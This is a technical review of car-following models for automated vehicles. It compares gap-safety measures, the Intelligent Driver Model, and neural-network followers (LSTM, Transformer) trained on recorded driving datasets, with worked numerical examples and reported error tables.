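# Learned car-following models for automated vehicles and the safety of the gaps they keep

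## The car-following task and the measures of a safe gap

A car-following model is a rule that computes how a vehicle speeds up and slows down behind another vehicle in the same lane. Researchers have written such rules since the 1950s, mostly to simulate traffic. Zhang, Jin and colleagues point out in *Car-Following Models* (2023) that adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a distance from the one ahead, works on the same basic principles. For most of this history the rule was an equation with a few parameters. Since the early 2000s researchers have also trained neural networks for car following, either on recordings of human drivers or by trial and error in simulation, and some propose using these networks to control automated vehicles. Whether the resulting gaps are safe depends partly on the measure, because the same gap can be safe by one common measure and unsafe by another.

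### The simulation loop

The vehicle ahead is the leader and the vehicle behind it is the follower. The model controls only the follower. The gap, s, is the distance in metres from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper. If v is the follower's speed and u the leader's, the closing speed is v − u, which is positive when the gap is shrinking.

Conventions vary, and many papers subtract the speeds the other way round. *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors* (Jin, 2025) measures spacing from rear bumper to rear bumper, so its comfortable spacing of 7 m between stopped cars leaves about 2 m of clear road if the cars are 5 m long.

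Most models take the follower's speed, the gap and the closing speed as their input, called the state. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) gives the general form as a = f(S; λ), where a is the follower's acceleration, S is the state and λ is the set of parameters. The function f can be a one-line formula or a large neural network.

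A car-following model that ignores closing speed can produce collisions. The optimal velocity model, a well-known formula from 1995, sets the follower's target speed from the gap alone. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, noted that with typical settings this model avoids crashes only if the follower adapts its speed with a time constant below 0.9 s, whereas realistic values run from about 10 s in cities to 40 s on freeways. Hou, Kusari and Lin (2025), in *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion*, saw frequent collisions when they first simulated the original model, and they replaced it with a modified version.

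An acceleration is not yet a trajectory. To get one, a simulator runs a loop, which Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write out for a time step of 0.1 s. The model receives the state and returns an acceleration a. The simulator then computes:

new speed = v + a × 0.1

new closing speed = new speed − leader's new speed

new gap = s − (average of old and new closing speed) × 0.1

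Suppose the follower drives at 30 m/s, the leader holds 28 m/s, the gap is 30 m, and the model returns an acceleration of −1 m/s². After 0.1 s, the follower's speed has dropped to 29.9 m/s, the closing speed has dropped from 2.0 to 1.9 m/s, and the gap has shrunk by 0.195 m to 29.805 m. These three values are the model's next inputs. A 15 s following event takes 150 such steps.

In simulation, the leader usually follows a recorded path. Hou and colleagues, for example, reconstructed the leader's path from the radar of instrumented cars and then placed a simulated follower behind it. Researchers call this a closed-loop simulation because the model's own outputs determine the next state it receives. One-step prediction is easier because the model receives each state from the recording, so its errors don't accumulate.

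The way a simulation updates speed and position also has some influence on safety results. Jin warns that the standard method can produce a collision behind a stopped leader where a different one produces none. According to *The Intelligent-Driver Model and its Variants*, a documentation page for a public traffic simulator, time steps below 0.5 s all give essentially the same result for that model, but the simulator needs a special rule for stopping. Without it, a braking vehicle would end the step with a negative speed and roll backwards.

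### Three jobs and two tests

The oldest use of car-following models is to represent human drivers in traffic simulators. *Platooning Connected, Autonomous, and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) is a typical case, with one formula for the human-driven cars and separate control formulas for the automated ones. A model used this way should keep the gaps that people keep, because those gaps largely determine how many vehicles a lane can carry, but it doesn't need to reproduce human crashes. Treiber and Kesting, in *Car-Following Models based on Driving Strategies*, a chapter of their textbook on traffic flow, say that such models describe normal conditions and don't cover accidents, which almost always come from exceptional mistakes. But a formula that never collides is a poor tool for evaluating driving safety, as Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) observe in *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent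 Driver Model*.

A second use of driver models is to predict a neighbouring vehicle, for example whether the driver behind will make room for an automated car to merge. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2021), in *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles*, examined controllers that use driver models in this way. To their knowledge, nobody had validated the two most common choices of model for this use on natural driving data. They also explain that an average error in metres is not enough, because a predicted path can lie very close to the one the human drove and still run into a car in the next lane. They therefore check first whether the model predicts the right kind of manoeuvre, and only then how closely it matches the human driver's margins. A model that they rebuilt from an earlier controller had the right kind of manoeuvre in 40% of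 its predictions.

The third job is control, in which the model's output moves a real car. Jin asks that the model be both safe and human-like, and treats these as separate requirements. The usual reasons for human-like driving are that passengers feel comfortable and surrounding drivers can anticipate what the car will do. Jin adds that engineers time traffic signals for ordinary braking distances, so an automated car that needs much more room to brake could reach a changing light unable either to stop or to clear the junction.

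A car-following model needs one test for whether it reproduces human gaps and another for whether it keeps safe ones. *EnsembleFollower* (2023) reports both for the same models. It measures how well they reproduce human driving by comparing simulated gaps and speeds with the recorded ones, and gives the error as a percentage. It measures safety by the collision rate, the share of simulated events in which the follower runs into the leader. A low error does not guarantee a safe gap, since a model that perfectly copies a tailgating driver also follows too closely. A model that always stays four seconds behind the leader may never collide, but its error will be large.

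A car-following model used in a traffic simulator needs to be tested for how closely it resembles human driving. A model used as a controller needs to be tested for safety, and should aim to drive like a human only within safe limits. A model used as a predictor also has to resemble people, but Siebinga and colleagues would accept a fairly inaccurate one as "good enough" if the controller that relies on it still drives safely despite the prediction errors.

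A collision rate of zero is only limited evidence of safety, because the leaders in these simulations repeat recorded driving that was mostly uneventful. The database that Hou and colleagues used covers 160 drivers and contains no crashes. Treiber and Kesting note that people who drive with small gaps and small speed differences rely on the leader not to make a sudden emergency stop, and the leader usually doesn't. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) cautions that models calibrated on routine following may not hold in safety-critical situations. Judging a gap by what could have happened requires a measure of the gap itself.

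### Four measures of one gap

Safety researchers have dozens of measures of a safe gap, called surrogate safety measures. They substitute for crash counts, which accumulate slowly and leave out near misses. In *PRISMA*, de Gelder, Adjenughwure and colleagues (2023) stress that these measures typically assume something about what both vehicles will do next, and that each applies only where its assumption holds. Four of them cover most of the literature on learned car-following models. The example used here is two cars on a motorway, both travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a gap of 30 m.

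The time gap is the simplest:

time gap = s / v

The time gap is the distance to the leader divided by the follower's speed, here 30/30, or 1 s. The follower's front bumper needs that long to reach the spot where the leader's rear bumper is now. German driving schools recommend 1.8 s, though many drivers keep less. The formula leaves out the leader's speed, so the time gap would still be 1 s if the leader were standing still and the follower were one second from impact.

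Time-to-collision, or TTC, brings the leader in:

TTC = s / (v − u)

Time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if both vehicles hold their present speeds. In the example the closing speed is zero, so TTC is undefined. It would also be undefined if the two cars were one metre apart, both travelling at 108 km/h. If the follower then began to close that gap at 0.1 m/s, TTC would be 10 s, which looks safe. Some researchers use the inverse, (v − u)/s, to avoid dividing by zero. *Reinterpreting Safety Thresholds as Neuron Spiking Thresholds* (2026) sets this inverse to 0 whenever the vehicles are not on a collision course, but the value can then be 0 whether the gap is one metre or a hundred.

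Next comes the constant deceleration that the follower needs to avoid contact, which the literature abbreviates as DRAC:

needed deceleration = (v − u)² / (2s)

The formula applies the physics of braking distance to the follower's speed relative to the leader. A vehicle that brakes at a constant rate b from a speed w covers w²/(2b) before it stops, and the follower has to lose its closing speed within the distance s. De Gelder and colleagues describe the measure as the speed difference divided by the closing time, but using TTC as the closing time gives twice the correct value. Under constant braking the closing speed averages half its initial value, so the gap takes twice the TTC to close. In the example the needed deceleration is 0. The formula assumes that the leader keeps its speed and that the follower brakes at once. The result also means little unless it is compared with the available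 braking, since 5 m/s² is feasible on dry asphalt but not on ice.

The stopping margin drops the assumption that the leader carries on as before. Suppose the leader brakes to a standstill at rate L, and the follower responds after a reaction time r and brakes at rate B. The leader covers u²/(2L). The follower covers vr before braking begins and v²/(2B) after that. Hence:

needed gap = vr + v²/(2B) − u²/(2L)

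stopping margin = s − needed gap

Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s, 30 m apart. The leader brakes at 8 m/s², and the follower brakes at 6 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 s. The follower travels 30 m before it brakes and 75 m while braking, a total of 105 m. The leader stops in 56.25 m, so the follower needed a gap of 48.75 m. It had only 30 m, which gives a stopping margin of −18.75 m. The cars collide about 3.5 s after the leader starts to brake, at a closing speed of roughly 13 m/s (47 km/h).

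One second into this event, just before the follower brakes, the leader has slowed to 22 m/s and the gap has shrunk to 26 m.

| Measure | At the start | After 1 s of leader braking | What the formula leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 1.0 s | 0.87 s | The leader's speed |
| TTC | none | 3.25 s | Any change of speed |
| Needed deceleration | 0 | 1.2 m/s² | The leader's braking |
| Stopping margin | −18.75 m | −18.75 m | How likely such braking is |

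If the leader keeps braking at 8 m/s² and the follower can brake at no more than 6 m/s², the crash is already unavoidable at this point. Yet the needed deceleration is only 1.2 m/s², which is gentler than everyday comfortable braking. Treiber and Kesting give a version of the formula that includes the leader's current deceleration. For this state, it yields a more accurate value of 8 m/s², which exceeds the follower's limit.

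The stopping margin depends heavily on the assumed reaction time of the follower and the assumed braking rates of both vehicles. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) uses a variant in which both vehicles brake at 3.3 m/s² and the follower reacts after 1 s. With equal speeds and equal braking, the two braking distances cancel and only the reaction distance is left, so the 30 m gap has a margin of zero. Zhu and colleagues limited their simulated follower to accelerations between −3 and 3 m/s², the range in their recordings. A follower with that limit would need a gap of 123.75 m behind a leader braking at 8 m/s².

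The formula also compares only the vehicles' stopping positions. If the follower brakes harder than the leader, they can touch before either has stopped. If the two rates in the example are swapped, so that the leader brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower at 8 m/s², the needed gap falls to 11.25 m, but the cars come 12 m closer before drawing apart again. With a gap of 11.5 m, they would collide even though the gap satisfies the formula. Zhang and colleagues mention a modification that handles this case in Gipps's 1981 rule, which solves the stopping condition for the highest safe speed.

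Treiber and Kesting give some reason to think a worst-case measure is too strict. A follower that always prepares for a full emergency stop brakes violently whenever someone merges in front of it, in situations that human drivers regard as only mildly critical. A negative stopping margin means that the follower's safety depends on the leader not braking as hard as the measure assumes, not that a crash will happen. The margin is still useful for an automated vehicle that will repeat the same gap over millions of kilometres, because the other three measures don't show this dependence. In the example, the margin turns positive at a time gap of about 1.63 s, a little below the driving-school figure.

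### The Intelligent Driver Model

Papers on learned followers usually need an equation to compare against, and the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, is the standard choice. Treiber and colleagues introduced it in 2000. By May 2025 the original paper had 3,458 citations in the Web of Science, the most of any classic car-following model in the count by Zhou and colleagues. In the form that most papers now use, it reads:

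acceleration = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + max(0, vT + v(v − u) / (2√(ab)))

The first two terms in the brackets describe acceleration on an open road. The car accelerates at its maximum rate a from a standstill, and its acceleration falls to zero as its speed v approaches the desired speed v₀. The exponent is technically a sixth parameter, but nearly everyone sets it to 4.

The third term represents braking and is the square of the desired gap d divided by the actual gap s. When the two gaps are equal, the term is 1 and cancels the maximum acceleration. Halving the actual gap quadruples the braking.

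The desired gap has three parts. The minimum gap s₀ is the distance between cars in a standing queue. The product vT adds a distance that grows with speed, where T is the desired time gap. The last part adds room when the follower is closing in, and depends on b, the deceleration the driver finds comfortable. For highways, Treiber and Kesting suggest a desired speed of 120 km/h, T = 1 s, s₀ = 2 m, a = 1 m/s² and b = 1.5 m/s².

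The closing part of the formula brings the needed deceleration toward the comfortable rate b. If a car is approaching a standing obstacle and the other terms are ignored, the needed deceleration is v²/(2s), and the IDM brakes at the square of that divided by b. When the needed deceleration exceeds b, the car brakes harder than necessary, which brings the needed deceleration back down. When it is below b, the car brakes less than necessary, and the needed deceleration rises toward b. In Treiber and Kesting's example, a car is travelling at 54 km/h when a light turns red 60 m ahead, so the needed deceleration is 1.9 m/s². By this part of the formula, a driver with b = 1 m/s² starts braking at about 3.5 m/s², and one with b = 4 m/s² at about 0.9 m/s².

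In the motorway example, with the highway values, the desired gap is 32 m and the IDM brakes softly, at 0.8 m/s². But the car settles at a gap of about 55 m, because at 30 m/s it is close to its desired speed and the open-road term is weak. Treiber and Kesting count this as a defect, because the car doesn't keep the time gap that T specifies, and their improved version settles at exactly 32 m. The stopping calculation requires 48.75 m, so the original formula's gap is long enough and the improved version's is almost 17 m too short. The repair makes the parameters more meaningful and the traffic more realistic, but it also removes an unintended safety margin.

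Several authors call the IDM collision-free. Zhou and colleagues add the condition that the braking stays within physical limits, and the claim depends heavily on that condition. The IDM has no reaction time, so it would start to brake as soon as the leader did. If it instead starts from the state in the table, one second late, it computes a deceleration of almost 25 m/s², whereas Jin puts emergency braking on a dry road at about 9 m/s². *Limitations and Improvements of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM)*, by Albeaik, Bayen and colleagues, also shows that for certain starting states the computed speeds become negative or even diverge to minus infinity.

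The IDM can still serve as a yardstick for accuracy. Zhu and colleagues chose it because an earlier comparison had found it the best of the traditional models. But its advantage over the others can be small. Hou and colleagues tuned five formulas to the same recordings of congested traffic and found that they performed about equally well. All five failed to reproduce the same driver habits, such as letting the car coast or creep forward at idle. A network that reproduces recorded gaps more accurately than the IDM therefore imitates ordinary driving better than a good six-parameter model does.

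### Networks, training data and test data

A neural network is also a formula, but its form is not based on reasoning about driving. It passes the state through layers of simple units, and the last layer outputs the acceleration. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The weights are the network's parameters. There are often thousands of them, and no single weight corresponds to a time gap or a braking limit. The first example that Zhu and colleagues cite dates from 2003 and had four layers, with the gap, the follower's speed, its desired speed and the relative speed as inputs.

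Training data are the examples a computer program uses to set those weights. In the simplest case, each example pairs a recorded state with the acceleration the driver chose, and the program repeatedly adjusts the weights to bring the network's output closer to the driver's choice. A similar process, called calibration, adjusts at most six numbers in the IDM.

Test data are recordings that researchers hold back from training to check whether the network has learned something general or only memorised its examples. Passing this test shows that the network can handle new samples of the same kind of driving, which may cover only a narrow range of situations. Zhu and colleagues used 2,000 following periods from 20 Shanghai drivers, all on expressways and freeways. They kept only stretches of more than 15 s behind the same leader, so neither the training data nor the test data include the moment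 when another car cuts in ahead of the follower.

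## How neural networks learn to follow from recorded driving

In behaviour cloning, a network learns to match what recorded drivers did. Zhou, Laval and colleagues (2020), in *Review of Learning-based Longitudinal Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, found that this was still the self-driving industry's main way of teaching networks when to speed up and slow down. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) reports that it works for simple tasks such as freeway following, where recordings can cover most of the situations that arise, but that small errors can still build up once the network drives on its own outputs.

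### One training example

A car-following event is recorded as a table with one row per moment. In *FollowNet*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) put five public datasets into one such format, with each event lasting at least 15 s. At ten rows a second, an event has at least 150 rows, each containing the gap, the follower's speed and the relative speed. For example, six seconds into an event, the follower might be driving at 30 m/s, 30 m behind a leader at 28 m/s, and braking at 0.6 m/s².

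A network without memory receives a single row at a time. A network with memory receives a window of recent rows, for example the last ten, which cover one second. A ten-row window that slides along a 150-row event one row at a time yields 141 training examples.

The numbers pass through the layers, and the network returns an acceleration of −1.0 m/s². The driver's was −0.6, so the error is −0.4 and its square is 0.16. The program then works out, for every weight, how fast the squared error would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the gradient. Each weight takes a small step against it:

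new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Suppose a unit in the last hidden layer has the value 0.8 and feeds the output through a single weight. The gradient for that weight is 2 × (−0.4) × 0.8 = −0.64. With a learning rate of 0.001, the weight rises by 0.00064, which by itself moves the output from −1.0 to about −0.9995. The program also adjusts the other weights and repeats the procedure for all the examples, usually averaging the gradient over a batch before each step. Training takes from ten to more than a hundred passes through the data.

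Chen and colleagues randomly assign 70% of the events to training, 15% to choosing settings such as the number of layers, and 15% to testing. The network is therefore tested on new events, but these may involve drivers and roads that also appear in the training events.

### The recordings and what the filters remove

*Urban Deceleration Behavior Modes Under Scene Context* (2026) credits the NGSIM dataset with moving the field in the mid-2000s from deriving formulas to fitting them to data. The US Federal Highway Administration made the dataset by filming traffic from above. NGSIM is still commonly used, but it supplies only 1,930 of the roughly 81,000 events in FollowNet. Half of FollowNet's events come from the Safety Pilot, a US government trial of communication between vehicles.

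| Dataset | Recording method | Roads | Events in FollowNet | Typical following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM (I-80) | Fixed cameras above the road | US freeway | 1,930 | Long events, over 35 s on average |
| HighD | Drone video at six German sites | Motorways | 12,540 | Around 80 km/h, time gaps near 1 s |
| Safety Pilot | Sensors on instrumented cars | Expressways, city streets | 40,905 | Around 60 and 110 km/h, gaps of about 25 m |
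| Waymo | Cameras and laser scanners on automated cars | Expressways, city streets | 1,440 | Low speeds, the smallest average gap |
| Lyft | Cameras and laser scanners on automated cars | City streets | 24,093 | The largest gaps and time gaps |

In some of these recordings, software controls the following car. The Lyft data contain both people following automated cars and automated cars following people, and a network trained on the second kind learns to imitate Lyft's software. Zhou, Laval and colleagues complain that in many open datasets nobody can tell whether a human, an ordinary cruise control or a learned model was driving.

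Researchers disagree about the traffic conditions in the datasets. Chen and colleagues suspect that Waymo's small gaps come from congested city streets, whereas Zhou, Laval and colleagues list Waymo's traffic as light. Chen and colleagues describe the I-80 recording, which runs from 4:00 to 4:15 p.m., as fairly smooth traffic before the evening peak, while *A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes the same 15 minutes as peak traffic.

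A program extracts car-following events from a longer recording by finding stretches in which the leader's identification number stays the same for at least 15 s. The two cars must also be in the same lane or, if the data don't include lanes, less than 2 m apart sideways. Chen and colleagues then drop events in which the cars stand still more than 90% of the time.

The identification rule removes cut-ins from all five datasets, as it did from the Shanghai recordings. It also removes the end of some dangerous episodes. Hard braking can remain in the data as long as both cars stay in their lane. If the follower swerves out of the lane to avoid a collision, the event ends before the swerve, and it is discarded if it had lasted less than 15 s.

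Some researchers filter by the gap itself. The pre-processing in *Car-Following Modeling Incorporating Driving Memory* deals with "fake collisions", cases where the recorded distance is too small. Many of these must be measurement errors, but a distance threshold can't separate bad measurements from real near misses, which are the examples a model most needs to learn to follow safely.

The remaining data still need smoothing, because computing acceleration from positions magnifies small errors. At ten samples a second, a 10 cm error in a single position changes the computed acceleration by 20 m/s², about twice the deceleration a car can achieve in an emergency stop. Chen and colleagues use a Savitzky-Golay filter, which fits a polynomial to a few neighbouring points and replaces the middle point with the polynomial's value. The common version that smooths least fits a parabola to five points.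 It reduces a one-sample spike of −6 m/s² to −2.9 m/s² and leaves the middle of a one-second brake unchanged. A longer window removes more noise but also makes real braking look weaker.

### Feedforward networks and LSTMs

The feedforward network is the oldest neural design. It computes an acceleration from the current state and carries no information over to the next step. Such networks can be small. In *Calibration and Evaluation of Car-Following Models for Autonomous Shuttles*, Favero and Elefteriadou (2026) chose one with four layers of 41 units, or about 5,400 weights.

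A network that receives only the current gap and the two vehicles' speeds always produces the same output for the same values. Those values can be identical whether the follower has been closing in on a slow leader for five seconds or the leader braked only a moment ago, yet a human driver would probably react differently in the two cases. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Capturing Car-Following Behaviors by Deep Learning*, therefore gave their network the speeds and gaps from the last few time intervals, and their simulations became significantly more accurate than those of existing models.

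The LSTM, or long short-term memory network, was designed for such series. It reads the window one row at a time and carries a set of stored numbers, the cell state c, from row to row:

c(t) = f(t) × c(t−1) + i(t) × g(t)

Here g is new content computed from the current row and the previous output, and i is the input gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of g enters the cell. The forget gate f, also between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old content stays. After ten rows, 35% of a stored value remains if f is 0.9, and 90% remains if f is 0.99. The network recomputes both gates at every row, using weights it learns along with all the others. A third gate controls how much of the cell reaches the output. In FollowNet, a last step squeezes the result into the range from −1 to 1 and multiplies it by an acceleration limit, so this LSTM can't output braking that is physically impossible.

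Chen and colleagues trained both kinds of network on each dataset, then used them to simulate the following vehicle in each test event, with the lead vehicle moving as recorded. The figures below are mean squared errors of the gap, in square metres. The IDM had one set of parameters per dataset.

| Dataset | IDM | Feedforward | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGSIM | 54.97 | 29.00 | 23.86 |
| HighD | 27.50 | 24.06 | 22.90 |
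| Safety Pilot, first set | 368.95 | 56.01 | 70.69 |
| Safety Pilot, second set | 138.69 | 24.14 | 22.49 |
| Waymo | 39.17 | 16.79 | 13.75 |
| Lyft | 104.32 | 26.06 | 25.71 |

Taking the square root of these values gives errors in metres. On NGSIM, the typical gap error falls from 7.4 m with the IDM to 5.4 m with the feedforward network and 4.9 m with the LSTM. Most of the improvement comes from replacing the formula with a network. Compared with the feedforward network, the LSTM's memory lowers the squared error by 18% on NGSIM and Waymo but by only 1% on Lyft, and on the first Safety Pilot set the LSTM does clearly worse. On HighD, even replacing the formula with a network helps little, and a stimulus-response formula from the 1950s scored 23.76, slightly better than the feedforward network.

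An LSTM takes more computation to train, needs a full window of history before its first output, and can do badly on small datasets. Favero and Elefteriadou compared eight learned models and two formulas on about 4,000 s of driving by automated shuttle buses in Orlando. A method based on decision trees came first overall and the feedforward network second. The LSTM produced stable positions but unstable speeds and accelerations. This is weak evidence against memory in general, because the feedforward network also received the shuttle's previous speed and acceleration, and because the LSTM, with one example per second, had more weights than training examples.

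### Reaction delay and sequence-to-sequence models

Human drivers react after a delay, and several researchers have tried to build that delay into the network. The simplest way is to give the network an earlier state instead of the current one. Zhu and colleagues tried this with a feedforward network in their 2019 study, and it performed worse than the same network without the delay. One likely reason is that a fixed delay leaves out the newest measurements even when the driver was already responding to them.

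*A sequence to sequence learning based car-following model for multi-step predictions* (Ma and Qu, 2020) uses a design originally developed for tasks such as translation. An encoder condenses the recent states into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns this list into a series of future steps. Input and output can differ in length, and the output can begin some time after the input ends, so the model can represent a delay. Ma and Qu report that the model reproduced recorded trajectories better than the IDM and a plain LSTM. In simulated lines of cars, it also reproduced hysteresis, the tendency of drivers to keep different gaps at the same speed when speeding up than when slowing down. When they added information about cars further ahead, the simulated traffic became more accurate and more stable.

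Predicting a series of steps and reproducing human reaction delay are less useful for a controller than for a traffic simulation. A controller that carries out a series of predicted steps drives for a while on old information. Recomputing the series at every step and using only the first value avoids this, but makes little use of the other predictions. It also makes little sense to copy a human delay into a machine that could react sooner, since a longer reaction time requires a longer gap.

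### The Transformer

An LSTM passes information along row by row, so information from the start of the window reaches the output only if every step in between retains it. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, links every row directly with every other. Zhu, Du and colleagues (2022) adapted it to car following in *TransFollower*, using 112,597 car-following events from 60 drivers in Shanghai. They cut each event to 15 s, gave the model the first 4 s and had it predict the follower's speed for the remaining 11 s.

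The first 4 s make 40 rows of three numbers: gap, speed and relative speed. The encoder expands each row to 256 numbers and adds a learned code for its position in time. From each row it then computes three vectors, called query, key and value, by multiplying the row with three learned matrices. To update row i, it compares the query of i with the key of every row j:

weight(i, j) = softmax over j of (query(i) · key(j) / √k)

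The dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products, and k is the length of the vectors. Softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67%, 24% and 9%. The new row i is the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. This operation is called attention, and the model runs eight versions of it side by side, each with its own matrices.

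The decoder works the same way on 120 rows, which cover the last second of history and the 11 s to come. Each row holds the leader's speed and the follower's speed. In the future rows, where the follower's speed is unknown, the placeholder is its average speed over the last second of history. The decoder combines these rows with one another and the encoder's output, and returns all the future speeds at once. It doesn't predict each step from its previous prediction, so errors can't accumulate that way. The simulator then computes the gaps from the two speeds.

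Zhu, Du and colleagues scored the models by adding the mean squared errors of gap and speed. TransFollower's total error was 8.07, compared with 22.5 for the IDM, 31.8 for an LSTM and 50.6 for a feedforward network. Both older networks did worse than the IDM here, although they beat it on every FollowNet dataset. The feedforward network was at a particular disadvantage because it received only the decoder's inputs, which were all speeds, and a model can hardly reproduce the gap without knowing it.

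TransFollower's decoder receives the leader's true speed for the next 11 s. Zhu, Du and colleagues found that when the model predicts the follower's speed at a given moment, it places some of its attention on leader speeds that come later. Its gain over the IDM, which uses only the present state, may therefore come partly from this future information. Its gain over the LSTM does seem to come from the architecture, because the LSTM received the same future speeds. An automated car doesn't have these speeds, so to use TransFollower as a controller, engineers would need a second model to predict them. The published score doesn't include that model's errors.

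*Mind the Noise* (2026) also rates Transformers as more accurate than recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, at predicting traffic movements in general. But Transformers are much larger. TransFollower has about 2.6 million weights, judging by its stated dimensions. On the small and noisy shuttle dataset, Favero and Elefteriadou's Transformer performed evenly across their measures but was not the best overall. They attribute this to the lack of data.

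### What the loss measures

The formula that turns errors into the number to minimise is called the loss. Three losses are common in car following, each an average over all time steps:

acceleration loss = average of (model's acceleration − recorded acceleration)²

speed loss = average of (model's speed − recorded speed)²

gap loss = average of (model's gap − recorded gap)²

The acceleration loss is the easiest to use, because the network outputs an acceleration and each row of the recording contains the correct value. Favero and Elefteriadou chose it partly because decision trees can't easily learn any other target. To use the gap loss, the program has to simulate the event and trace each gap error back through all the earlier steps. Chen and colleagues use the gap loss, while Zhu, Du and colleagues combine speed and gap errors. Some researchers also include terms from traffic equations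 in the loss.

The choice matters because acceleration errors accumulate in the speed, and speed errors accumulate in the gap. If a model's acceleration is too high by a constant 0.1 m/s², then after t seconds its speed is too high by 0.1t m/s and its gap is too small by 0.05t² m. Over a 15 s event, the acceleration loss is only 0.01, but the gap loss is about 25 m², and the follower ends up 11.25 m too close. That distance is more than a third of the 30 m gap in the motorway example.

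Now suppose that the acceleration is instead too high by 1 m/s² in one step and too low by 1 m/s² in the next, and so on. The acceleration loss is 1, a hundred times larger. Yet the speed error never exceeds 0.1 m/s, and after 15 s the gap is off by only 0.75 m. By acceleration loss the second model looks far worse, although it keeps almost exactly the right gap. (A real network sees the gap shrink and may correct itself, so a constant error is an extreme case.)

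A low acceleration error does not show that a model has learned to respond to the leader. In *Explore the Use of Time Series Foundation Model for Car-Following Behavior Analysis*, Zeng and Yan (2025) used Chronos, a Transformer that Amazon had trained on many kinds of time series, to predict the acceleration of a Hyundai under adaptive cruise control on Italian motorways. The typical error was 0.60 m/s² without further training and 0.53 m/s² with it, about a third below the IDM's. One version did this using only the follower's past accelerations, with no information about the leader.

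The car's acceleration in this dataset averages zero, with a standard deviation of 0.6 m/s², so a model that always predicts zero acceleration would score about 0.6. Chronos without further training does no better than that, and the IDM does worse. A model that always predicts zero would never brake, even behind a slowing leader, so we can't tell from the score whether any of these models would keep a safe gap.

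When several losses are added together, one can dominate the sum because the terms have different units and sizes. Zhou, Yan and colleagues define their loss as the plain sum of the acceleration, speed and gap losses. For their ordinary LSTM, the test errors were 0.835 for acceleration, 0.811 for speed and 26.05 for the gap, so the gap accounts for 94% of the total. Minimising such a sum is nearly the same as minimising the gap loss alone, unless the researcher rescales the terms first.

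All of these formulas square the error, so they penalize a gap that is 5 m too short as much as one that is 5 m too long. Squaring also pushes the output towards an average. If half the drivers in some situation brake at 2 m/s² and the rest don't brake, the single prediction with the lowest squared error is 1 m/s², which none of them chose. This is one reason some models output a distribution.

### An LSTM that knows the driving regime

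Zhou, Yan and colleagues observe that the same driver follows differently when speeding up, slowing down or holding a steady speed, so they give their LSTM a label for the current driving regime as an extra input. The six regimes are four for following (steady, accelerating, decelerating, standing) and two for free driving (accelerating, cruising).

An algorithm labels the recordings. It splits each speed curve into short pieces and merges neighbouring pieces with similar slopes. It then estimates the follower's delay by stretching the follower's curve in time until it matches the leader's. The 15% of cases with the longest delays count as free driving, on the assumption that the leader has little effect on the follower there. Finally, the algorithm classifies the car as accelerating if the slope is above 0.5 m/s² and decelerating if it is below −0.5 m/s².

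This is too slow to repeat at every step of a simulation, so a second recurrent network predicts the regime from the last ten states. The LSTM then receives the gap, the speed, the relative speed and the predicted regime, and returns an acceleration. It trains first on recorded states and later on its own outputs.

All the data come from the same 15 minutes on a 400 m stretch of I-80. The 856 vehicle pairs in lanes 2 to 4 were used for training and validation, and the 185 pairs in lane 5 were used for testing. Pairs in lane 5 have about 46 s of data on average, compared with 27 s in the other lanes, which suggests that traffic in lane 5 was slower. Otherwise, the test conditions were close to the training conditions.

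| Model | Acceleration error | Speed error | Gap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.903 | 1.325 | 44.05 |
| LSTM | 0.835 | 0.811 | 26.05 |
| LSTM with regime | 0.375 | 0.684 | 19.25 |

The regime model's squared error for acceleration is 55 to 56% lower than that of three recurrent networks without the label, and 58% lower than the IDM's. Its squared error for the gap is only 26% lower than the plain LSTM's, which corresponds to a fall in root-mean-square error from 5.1 m to 4.4 m. This difference makes sense because the regimes are defined by acceleration. A label such as "decelerating" already narrows the range of likely accelerations, whereas the predicted gap also depends on accumulated earlier errors.

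For the median trajectory, the regime model's total error is only 7% below the plain LSTM's, so much of the average gain must come from a minority of difficult cases. The label may also not account for all of the gain, because the regime model contains a second network, as large as the first, that the plain LSTM lacks.

Zhou, Yan and colleagues also simulated two lines of eight followers, in which each car followed the simulated car ahead. In the line with mild speed waves, the ranking by acceleration error reversed: the plain LSTM had the smaller error, 0.306 against 0.339, but its gap error was larger, 7.1 m² against 6.1 m². The rankings were the same in the line with strong waves, so choosing between these two models by acceleration error would have meant picking the one that reproduces gaps less well.

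The fifth follower in the second line braked suddenly in the recording, in a way that didn't fit normal following. The typical gap error for this car was 5.9 m with the regime model, 8.4 m with the plain LSTM and 10 m with the IDM. The only other car that all three models take into account is the one directly ahead, and the driver may have been reacting to something else.

### Architectures from 2026

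*Active Simulation-Based Inference for Scalable Car-Following Model Calibration* (2026) uses a Transformer to help estimate which IDM parameters fit a recorded trajectory. The IDM formula, rather than the Transformer, then computes the accelerations.

*SSP-DMGTimeNet* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) predicts the motion of a line of five cars together. The model receives 5 s of history, with eight numbers for each car at each time step, and returns speeds, gaps and accelerations for the next 3 s. It predicts the first car along with the others, so unlike TransFollower it doesn't need future data as input.

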